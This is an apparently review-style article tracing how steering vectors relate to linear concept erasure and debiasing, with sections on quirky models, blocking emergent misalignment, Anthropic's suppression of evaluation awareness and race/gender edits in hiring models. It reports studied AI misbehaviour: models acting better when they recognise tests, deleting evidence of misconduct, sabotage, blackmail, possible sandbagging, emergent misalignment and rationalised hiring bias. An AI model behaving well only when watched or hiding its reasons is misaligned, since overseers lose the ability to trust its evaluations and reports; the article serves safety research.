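| LLaMA-3, no steering | 0.114 | 41.7% | 13.8% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.108 | 66.9% | 26.8% | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for reducing toxicity and for turning negative text positive. The sentiment claim depends on comparing steered LLaMA-3 with other methods run on older models. On OPT, PREADD-S changed sentiment more often than steering did in both directions, though its text was much less fluent. The toxicity results are also modest, since replacing OPT with an unsteered LLaMA-3 would have helped about as much as steering OPT did. Still, steering did fairly well against more elaborate methods, and it needs only two words and no training.

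### Adding compared with erasing

If h is a hidden state and s is a direction of length one, steering by addition computes

h′ = h + cs,

while erasing by projection computes

h′ = h − (h·s)s.

Researchers can get s in the same way for both methods, by contrasting examples that have a property with examples that lack it, but the goals differ. Turner and colleagues wanted the model to write more about love, and did not mind if a probe could still detect love in its hidden states. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to stop probes from detecting a chosen property.

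Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, as with "nurse" and "engineer" earlier, so the difference between the class averages doesn't change. By the LEACE theorem, a linear classifier can therefore still predict the property if it could before, however strong the steering.

The number of examples usually differs too. Activation addition can work with two prompts, while the main test of iterative nullspace projection used 15,000 gendered words, and the LEACE team fitted their erasers for language models on about 4.2 million tokens. Erasure needs more examples because an eraser can only equalise averages that its user has estimated well, whereas a steering vector only has to push the output in a direction that the user can check by reading it. The 2016 method is an exception, since Bolukbasi and colleagues erased a direction that they had estimated from only ten pairs.

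Later steering methods used more examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference in activations over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers. This gives the difference between the two class averages, the same direction that Haghighatkhah and colleagues had projected out in 2022.

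### Truthfulness and honesty

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added vectors to models' hidden activity to make their answers more truthful. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Linear probes on the hidden activity of LLaMA 7B told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. The hidden activity therefore seemed to contain information that the model was not using in its answers.

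The team trained a probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that passes information between words. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and for every new token they added

ασθ

to each head's output. Here θ is the head's direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of its output along that direction, and α is the strength, which they set to 15 in the main comparison.

They scored answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model can always avoid falsehoods by declining to comment. Steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For plain LLaMA 7B, steering raised it from 30.5% to 43.5%, but a prompt containing sample answers did better, at 49.5%. Combining the prompt with steering gave 51.4%.

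Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing θ on LLaMA 7B. A random direction gave a score of 31.2%, the probe's own weights gave 34.8%, and the difference between the averages for true and false answers gave 42.3%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had found much the same for erasure the year before, when one projection along the difference between averages was as effective as many along classifier weights. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also found that the difference between averages made the best steering vector. Steering researchers evidently discovered this independently of the work on erasure.

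In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues gathered such methods into a broader AI safety programme in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they run a model on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in honesty, subtract the hidden states within each pair, and take the first principal component of the differences. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough. Scoring possible answers along a direction for truth raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 32.3% to between 57% and 61%, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA 2.

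This is very close to how Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the gender direction, which was the first principal component of differences within pairs of words rather than prompts. Zou and colleagues also list three ways to use a direction: adding or subtracting it, adding it with the sign the hidden state already has along it, or projecting it out with the formula above.

Arditi and colleagues later found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) cites their paper.

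### Smile vectors, word arithmetic and controlled text

Each of the three 2023 papers has a related-work section, which names quite different ancestors.

| Paper | Ancestors it names | 2016 debiasing paper | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Image "smile vectors", word2vec analogies, controlled text generation | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Earlier steering vectors, controlled text generation, probes for truth | No | No |
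| Zou and colleagues | Cognitive neuroscience, word analogies, probes, activation addition | Yes, as evidence of bias in embeddings | Yes, including LEACE and amnesic probing |

The smile vectors came from image generation, where researchers had found directions that put a smile on a generated face. Adding more or less of one made the smile broader or fainter. Word2vec is the method behind the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of 2013. The work on controlled text includes a 2020 system that used a classifier to nudge a language model's hidden states towards a chosen attribute.

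Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), which used gradient descent to search for a vector that made GPT-2 produce a given sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a retrospective on that work, describes a further experiment that was even closer to activation addition. The researchers averaged the vectors for positive reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added the result to the model to make its text more positive. Turner and colleagues contributed a way to get such a vector without a search. So steering, like much of the research on debiasing, came from language processing, but from a different part of that field.

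The October 2024 version of the activation addition paper cites neither the 2016 debiasing paper nor iterative nullspace projection. The omission is understandable because activation addition adds a difference between vectors, as Mikolov and colleagues did in 2013, and Turner and colleagues cite them for it. The 2016 paper introduced a wide audience to removal, which activation addition does not use. The two methods seem to share an origin, rather than one deriving from the other.

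Zou and colleagues remove directions and cite researchers who had done so before. They credit Elazar and colleagues with showing that projecting out a probe's directions can reduce a model's performance. They cite the debiasing paper only for its early finding that word embeddings reflect gender bias in text, and don't mention that its method also removes a direction and finds it in nearly the same way as theirs.

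### What a missing citation can show

*Inference-Time Intervention* also cites neither paper, though at least one of its authors had probably come across nullspace projection. To see whether truth occupies more than one direction, Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance. This amounts to starting the second round of iterative nullspace projection, but they credit the idea to Roger's forum post from March 2023, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

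Roger was studying a method that looks for a direction separating true statements from false ones without using labels. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 runs, each required to find a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, but projecting out the difference between the averages for true and false statements reduced it to about 50% in one step. Roger credits Nora Belrose, later first author of *LEACE*, with the idea of repeating the search, and refers readers to iterative nullspace projection as a similar procedure.

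The post also thanks Oam Patel, joint first author of *Inference-Time Intervention*, for comments on drafts. The reference to nullspace projection may have been added too late for Patel to see it, but ignorance is a poor explanation for its absence from the later paper. Li and colleagues cite another paper, on the unrelated topic of fine-tuning, by Ravfogel and Goldberg, two of the inventors of nullspace projection. They probably just cited the source they had worked from.

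James Zou, who co-wrote the 2016 debiasing paper, also co-wrote a 2023 steering paper, *In-context Vectors*. (He is not the Andy Zou of *Representation Engineering*.) *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups the method in *In-context Vectors* with contrastive activation addition, describing both as averaging the differences between positive and negative examples or taking the principal direction of those differences. Turner and colleagues cite *In-context Vectors* as similar work that followed theirs, so they knew of a steering method co-developed by a debiasing researcher, though they may not have known about his debiasing work.

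Jorgensen and colleagues say that their method comes directly from a 2018 paper on word embeddings. The method in that paper subtracts the mean from the word vectors and then projects out the strongest remaining directions. It was meant to improve the vectors in general, not to reduce bias.

Steering researchers also duplicated each other's work. Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, although the two projects appeared within months of each other. If researchers in the same area can arrive at the same idea separately, then similar methods in fairness and alignment are weak evidence that those fields were isolated from each other.

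### When steering is a special case of LEACE

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved a direct mathematical link between steering and erasure in *MidSteer*. In what they call erasure mode, steering projects out the difference between the average hidden states with and without a concept. If the hidden states have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, as they do once LEACE has centred and whitened them, this is exactly what LEACE does.

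The proof follows quickly from the LEACE formula. Such vectors need no centring or whitening, so the formula reduces to the projection above, with s scaled to length one. Under these conditions, the simple projection is therefore the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, among all edits that multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant.

Real hidden states do not meet the conditions. Jorgensen and colleagues found non-zero means in a range of open models. If the covariance is the identity but the hidden states average 5 along s, projection removes the whole component along s, for a mean squared change of 1 + 25 = 26. LEACE leaves the average where it was and removes only the variation around it, for a mean squared change of 1. Both edits hide the concept equally well from linear classifiers, but projection disturbs the hidden states far more. Correlations also add to the disturbance,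 as in the earlier two-number example.

An experiment by Gaintseva and colleagues suggests that the difference can matter, at least for strong edits. Subtracting twice a hidden state's component along s reflects the state to the opposite side, which should replace a concept with its opposite. They tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness in Llama 2 7B, subtracting up to five times the component. At five times, plain steering cut the model's score for handling four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while a version with LEACE's whitening kept it at 8.47. At three times, both versions scored about the same as the original model.

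The proof covers steering by projection, not by addition, so activation addition is not a special case of LEACE. The formula in the proof is the "neutralize" step from 2016, without the rescaling and with a different choice of direction. Steering researchers who erased concepts this way were therefore using an operation that fairness researchers had already published and whose limits Gonen and Goldberg had tested in 2019. The proof cannot show whether they had read those papers, since a one-line formula is easy to reinvent.

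By 2026 the literatures on steering and concept erasure had begun to share references. Gaintseva and colleagues discuss iterative nullspace projection, LEACE and SPLINCE, and they build their own method on the theory of guardedness. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes a short history that lists the 2016 debiasing paper among the early precursors of steering and dates the adoption of steering for AI safety to late 2023.

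## Erasing directions in safety training and testing

### Knowledge in "quirky" models

Six months after *LEACE* appeared, its first author, Nora Belrose, helped apply the method to a problem in AI safety. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, December 2023) tested whether probes can recover correct answers from a model's hidden states when the model gives wrong ones. Such probes could help people supervise a model on questions whose answers they cannot check.

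The researchers needed models whose mistakes they understood. They prepared twelve sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight open models on each set, training them further on new examples, to produce 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition set, the answers for Bob treat a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so "21 + 34 = 65" is true and "21 + 34 = 55" is false.

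Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to follow either. With Bob, a probe that follows the output gets the wrong answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, and then calculated

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

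The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers when those answers are graded against the truth. The best method, logistic regression on the hidden states for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

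Erasure had only a supporting role in this experiment. Two of the seven probing methods need no labels. One of them appends each possible answer to a question, subtracts one resulting hidden state from the other, and takes the first principal component of these differences over many questions. The two states differ both in their last word and in whether the answer is right. Suppose that ending in "True" adds a vector t and ending in "False" subtracts it, while a right answer adds k and a wrong one subtracts it. The difference is then 2t + 2k when "True" is right and 2t − 2k when "False" is right. The probe might therefore learn to detect the last word instead of the right answer. LEACE removes t, leaving 2k or −2k.

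Linear erasure is enough here because the probes are linear and cannot use information that only a nonlinear classifier could find. But the study's best results do not depend on linear erasure. Both label-free methods recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers varied the questions' wording for one model, Mistral 7B, they recovered almost nothing with these methods but still recovered 83% with logistic regression on both answers.

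In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg asked whether debiasing removed gender from word vectors or only hid it from the measure in use. The same question applies to the training that taught the models to answer as Bob, which changed their answers but left the information behind them almost intact. On hard questions, probes trained with correct labels scored 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. The researchers hoped to find that the information had survived, whereas someone trying to remove gender would consider that a failure.

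Some probes do not find it reliably. In later layers, probes often followed the model's output instead of the truth, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing the layer. Some probes with random weights also scored reasonably well once their sign was set correctly, so a good score from a single probe is weaker evidence than it looks.

The team also edited hidden states along the probes' directions, using

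h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w,

where μ is the average hidden state and w is the probe's direction. This reflects each state along w to the other side of the average. Directions from the difference between averages changed the models' answers much more than directions from logistic regression did, in line with the earlier findings on erasure and steering. However, the edits had a relatively small effect in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

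A second result of the study was less robust. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned the typical hidden states for Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the absence of the name "Alice". They replaced the two names with 16 for each role and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. Detection became harder on most question sets, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

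All these models also answer truthfully on the questions used to train the probes. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model might instead use a mechanism that never tracks the truth but gives wrong answers only where nobody can check. Their probes have not been tested on such a model.

### Projecting out directions during fine-tuning

Erasure is more central to attempts to control what a model learns. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Developers may not know which training examples will cause it, which makes it hard to prevent by improving the data.

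Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning the same year. This method projects unwanted directions out of the model's hidden states during training, so that the model has to learn the task without them. They found these directions by comparing the model before and after a fine-tune, so someone must first train a misaligned model. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this method reduced misalignment by an order of magnitude, and describes a similar experiment that takes its directions from the original model.

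To find the directions, Nadaf ran each response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in hidden states came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the words of each response, then extracted the four strongest directions from many such averages for each of four subjects. Zou and colleagues had found directions in much the same way. The directions from the four subjects overlapped heavily, which suggests that they reflect a general idea of a reckless speaker.

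Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with and without the projection, and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Without the projection, 27.7% of answers to questions outside the training subject were misaligned. The projection reduced this to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

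The projection also stopped the model from learning the bad medical advice, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. A developer wouldn't want the model to give this advice anyway, but the result makes the experiment harder to interpret, because Nadaf cannot tell whether the projection removed something specific to misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its full score under the same projection, but this is weak reassurance because the score came from the same alignment grades.

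The random control also matches only the number of directions, not how much of the hidden state's activity they carry, so removing the chosen directions might do more general damage than removing random ones. Nadaf did test whether the effect came from the chosen directions' overlap with a direction associated with ordinary assistant behaviour. Misalignment still fell to zero after the overlap was taken out of the projection.

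The timing of the erasure also matters. When Nadaf projected the directions out after the model was already misaligned, as it generated text, misalignment fell by only 36%. The directions seem necessary for the behaviour to form under this kind of training, but a trained model can express much of it without them. Projection may also be a weaker intervention at that stage.

Nadaf tested whether editing a finished model's weights had removed the unwanted behaviour or only suppressed it. One edit stopped selected weights from writing along the chosen directions. Nadaf then added the directions back into the hidden states in increasing amounts, reasoning that a model without the behaviour should need a larger amount to show it again. The edited model needed no more than the unedited one. When Nadaf repeated the search for the directions in the edited model, about 97% of what the search found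 lay in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. The edit failed this test, which is much like what Gonen and Goldberg did when they trained a new classifier after a projection.

The projection during training did better on the check Nadaf ran for it, as misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data. This result is encouraging, but Nadaf used only one model and one fine-tuning method, and did not test whether the protected model could still play a bad character on request.

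Projection also behaved differently from subtraction. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that projecting out a similar direction during training reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen model. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the direction by subtraction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that subtraction pushes the model's component along the direction below zero, and that training can learn to offset this shift. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so there is no fixed shift to offset. This explanation is tentative because the steering result comes from a single training run per condition.

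Nadaf's bibliography calls iterative nullspace projection "the original project-out-a-concept-subspace method" and notes the resemblance to LEACE. It does not include the 2016 debiasing paper.

### When misalignment comes back

A milder alternative is to let the model use the unwanted directions but penalise any increase in their use. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They compared an ordinary model with a misaligned one and, from the features that had changed, kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the ordinary model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

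During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. If z is the strength of a feature in the model being trained and z₀ its strength in the copy, the penalty for a feature that promotes misalignment is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)².

The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature beyond its original level. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to learning the task.

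In the main experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of bad advice or insecure code at a time, aiming to teach it that narrow behaviour without making it misaligned elsewhere. At one setting of λ, misalignment fell by 93% on average over six subjects. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising random features did not give the same protection.

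This is better evidence than Nadaf's that broad misalignment can be separated from the narrow behaviour, because here the model still learned the bad advice. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

They considered whether layers after the penalised one had learned to get round the penalty. Freezing those layers did not stop misalignment from returning, so this could not be the whole explanation. They then searched the newly misaligned model for features again and found others at the same layer that could steer its behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

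The same pattern occurs with iterative nullspace projection. Fine-tuning makes the problem harder because the model can change its hidden states in response. Belrose and colleagues had feared that such a model might store information nonlinearly, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model apparently had the easier option of using other features that they had not penalised.

### Suppressing signs of being tested

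Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that such recognition partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

Anthropic tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested, to see how this affected its behavior. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, describes 14 vectors that might represent this recognition, called evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, Anthropic subtracted the hidden state for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". Anthropic then subtracted a multiple of one of the 14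 vectors from the model's hidden state at every token.

In the main test, 100 invented scenarios gave the model a chance to act unethically, often for its own benefit. In one, it could delete files that revealed misconduct. The table gives results for this test and two others.

| Test | Answers that mention being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
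|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but many had little or no effect on its actions. Ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. This is reassuring, but the control matches only the ten chosen features, because Anthropic scaled the four prompt-based vectors differently. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strength to make effects visible without ruining the answers, so the highest figures are not estimates of the model's behavior in ordinary use.

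The steered model never did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage tests. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it did worse than Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, but that the final model also became better behaved for other reasons.

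In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some of the vectors again increased bad behaviour, and by more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. With one feature suppressed, it agreed to maximise a mine's output after learning that toxic runoff was poisoning villagers.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. The steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, since in the file-deletion example the model acted without its usual discussion of the ethics. A vector might also combine evaluation awareness with a representation of ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because the prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Kumar and colleagues had identified a similar danger in erasure. Evaluation awareness also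 need not mean deception, since recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles.

Anthropic's test steers the model by subtracting a vector, which does not erase the information about whether it is being tested. A linear probe at that layer could still distinguish tests from ordinary use as well as before, although the subtraction may keep the model's awareness of being tested from influencing its behaviour.

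A drop in remarks about testing also does not show that the model has stopped recognising tests. Anthropic suggests that some vectors may affect what the model says more than what it recognises. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested in comparable scenarios, so counting such remarks would reveal very little about them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), no earlier method could identify individual cases where a model recognised a test without saying so, while also keeping remarks about testing rare.

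Researchers can check the procedure on a model whose response to tests they already know. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. The steering vector came from the original model, before this training, so it could not simply encode the trained habit. This is good evidence that steering can work, but adding type hints is much simpler than deciding whether to delete evidence.

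The vectors may also be less specific than they appear. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a LessWrong post, a direction computed from the difference between averages separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score of about 0.99 when the framings were familiar, but only about 0.81 with new framings in a matched format. Simple baselines such as random directions and prompt length reached about 0.64. The direction therefore captures a real difference between the prompts, but its first score depended a good deal on familiar wording and format.

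Anthropic repeated its experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, using some of the prompts from Hua et al. to construct its vectors. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. The random control was less reassuring than before, because random features had a similar but weaker effect. Part of the increase therefore probably came from steering itself. Results on two tests of harmful actions did not change. In a blackmail test, some vectors slightly increased misaligned actions, while random features did not.

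The results were also mixed on tests of flattery and of whether the model would help deceive a user. Several vectors made its behaviour worse, some made it better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to severely affect these tests. To check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on questions about laboratory biology, Anthropic also suppressed both evaluation awareness and refusal, and found no significant change.

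Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that its hidden states appear largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

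## Race and gender directions in hiring models, 2025

In 2025, Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic applied recent interpretability methods to the original fairness problem. They edited the hidden states of language models that screen job applicants so that race and gender would stop affecting who gets an interview. Companies already use such software, and some face lawsuits over it. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

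### Prompts against bias

Karvonen and Marks gave each model the same résumé several times, changing only details such as the name to suggest a different race or gender, and asked it whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the percentage-point difference in interview rates. Four open models showed gaps of less than 2 points when given a bare prompt with an instruction not to discriminate.

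The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, even though the instruction against bias stayed in place. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

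The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks cut every phrase about diversity. Such phrases, like the praise for a broad range of perspectives on Meta's page, might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. The prompts were still less realistic than they might sound, since most described the company at length but barely described the job.

Other studies found gaps in the same direction for most recent models, but not of the same size. Gao and colleagues showed 24,024 pairs of profiles to 14 models, with each pair differing only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. The largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap. Gao and colleagues'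 prompts named the company but did not describe its culture, which may be why the gaps were smaller.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is a plausible cause. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) estimated how much each attribute influenced models' choices between two candidates. The coefficient for being a woman was 0.025 in raw models and 0.136 in models trained to follow instructions, and the coefficient for being Black rose from 0.019 to 0.094. But the coefficient for education rose just as steeply, from 0.021 to 0.133, so the training may have made the models more responsive to everything in an application, including attributes they should ignore.

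The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same military background. It described Williams's skills as transferable and faulted Baker for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

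This matters to alignment researchers because many hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. A model can easily rationalise its decision about a résumé, since it can decide without working through any steps. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model cannot do without it. The result is also not evidence of deliberate concealment, because it is unclear whether the models "knew" that they were biased.

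### Moving hidden states to the midpoint

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which sets a hidden state's component along a direction to a chosen value instead of to zero. They found the directions with a synthetic dataset about discrimination. For race, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on examples for Black and White people, and average each group's hidden states at every layer.
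2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to get a direction u of length one.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages, and let b be its component along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace the hidden state v at every layer and every token with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Every edited hidden state then has the component b along u. Gender gets the same correction with its own direction and midpoint, and the full formula subtracts both corrections at once. Unless the two directions are perpendicular, this leaves a little of each attribute behind, much as Schmidt's two subtractions did in 2015.

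Affine concept editing usually changes the hidden states much less than projecting out u. Suppose the averages for the two groups are 52 and 48 along u, so that b, their midpoint, is 50. Affine concept editing moves a hidden state at 53 by 3, while projection moves it by 53. Projection puts the hidden states in a region that may never have occurred in training, and the later layers may not process them properly.

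In early trials, setting the hidden states' components along u to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but severely impaired the two Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks think this may be because Gemma-3's hidden states are unusually long vectors. If their components along u are also large, setting those components to zero is a much bigger edit.

The method comes from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They argue that zero is not a natural "off" position for a concept, because hidden states often lie far from zero and a model's usual level of most behaviours is not "none". Let r⁺ be the average hidden state with a behaviour, r⁻ the average without it, and r the difference r⁺ − r⁻. Writing proj(x) for the part of x along r, their edit is

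v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr.

Setting α to 0 gives the edited state the component typical of the behaviour's absence, and setting it to 1 gives the component typical of its presence. Of the earlier methods, projection keeps only v − proj(v) from this formula, and steering by addition keeps only v + αr. Neither racial group is the neutral one, so race has no "absence", and Karvonen and Marks in effect set α to ½.

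When the two groups are equally large, their midpoint is also the overall average, so the edit amounts to LEACE without the whitening. Marshall and colleagues, who include *LEACE*'s first author, tried LEACE itself in preliminary steering experiments and found that it did not help and often made things worse. LEACE changes the hidden states less than this edit does, but the smallest change is evidently not always the best one for a running model.

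The 2016 team had encountered a version of this problem, so the "equalize" step of hard debiasing measures each word from the midpoint of its pair.

### Results on real résumés

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, typically to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. This required access to hidden states, so the researchers could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They also did not compare the edit with fine-tuning.

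The directions transferred well even though they came from short synthetic examples on which the models already showed no bias, while the tests used real résumés and long company descriptions. The models must therefore have represented race and gender similarly in both settings, whether or not those attributes affected the decision.

A harder test removed the applicants' names and email addresses and signalled race only through college affiliations. The models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this bias too, even though its race direction came from names. Deleting names, the obvious alternative, would not have helped here, since the bias appeared without them. For Japanese applications, however, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that deleting names almost eliminated a bias towards women, while an instruction to ignore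 gender failed in all five models.

The unwanted side effects varied by model. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted when the prompt included company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
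| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. That seems right for Mistral, but probably not for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising every group to the rate of the most favoured one would raise the average acceptance rate by about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the largest reported, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

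### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Two months earlier, a similar study by Nguyen and Tan (2025), *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had reached a less encouraging conclusion. It tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applications for university places and jobs. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and just under 50% of those with Black names. Gemma 2B dates from 2024, so not all newer models had shifted towards favouring Black candidates.

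Nguyen and Tan used a trained search procedure to find a subspace, or set of directions, rather than taking the difference between averages. They trained it to find directions along which swapping in another applicant's values would change the decision in the same way as swapping the names. The subspace they used for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the 2,048 in a hidden state. They then edited one layer at the last token, either replacing the values in the subspace with their average over all races or setting them to zero.

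Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions for the same qualifications under four races, averaged over applicants. It ranges from 0 to 50.

| Task and edit to Gemma | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | – |
| Admissions, average | 5.75 | +5.0 points |
| Admissions, zero | 2.60 | +7.6 points |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | – |
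| Hiring, average | 5.31 | +2.3 points |
| Hiring, zero | 0.00 | −64.4 points |

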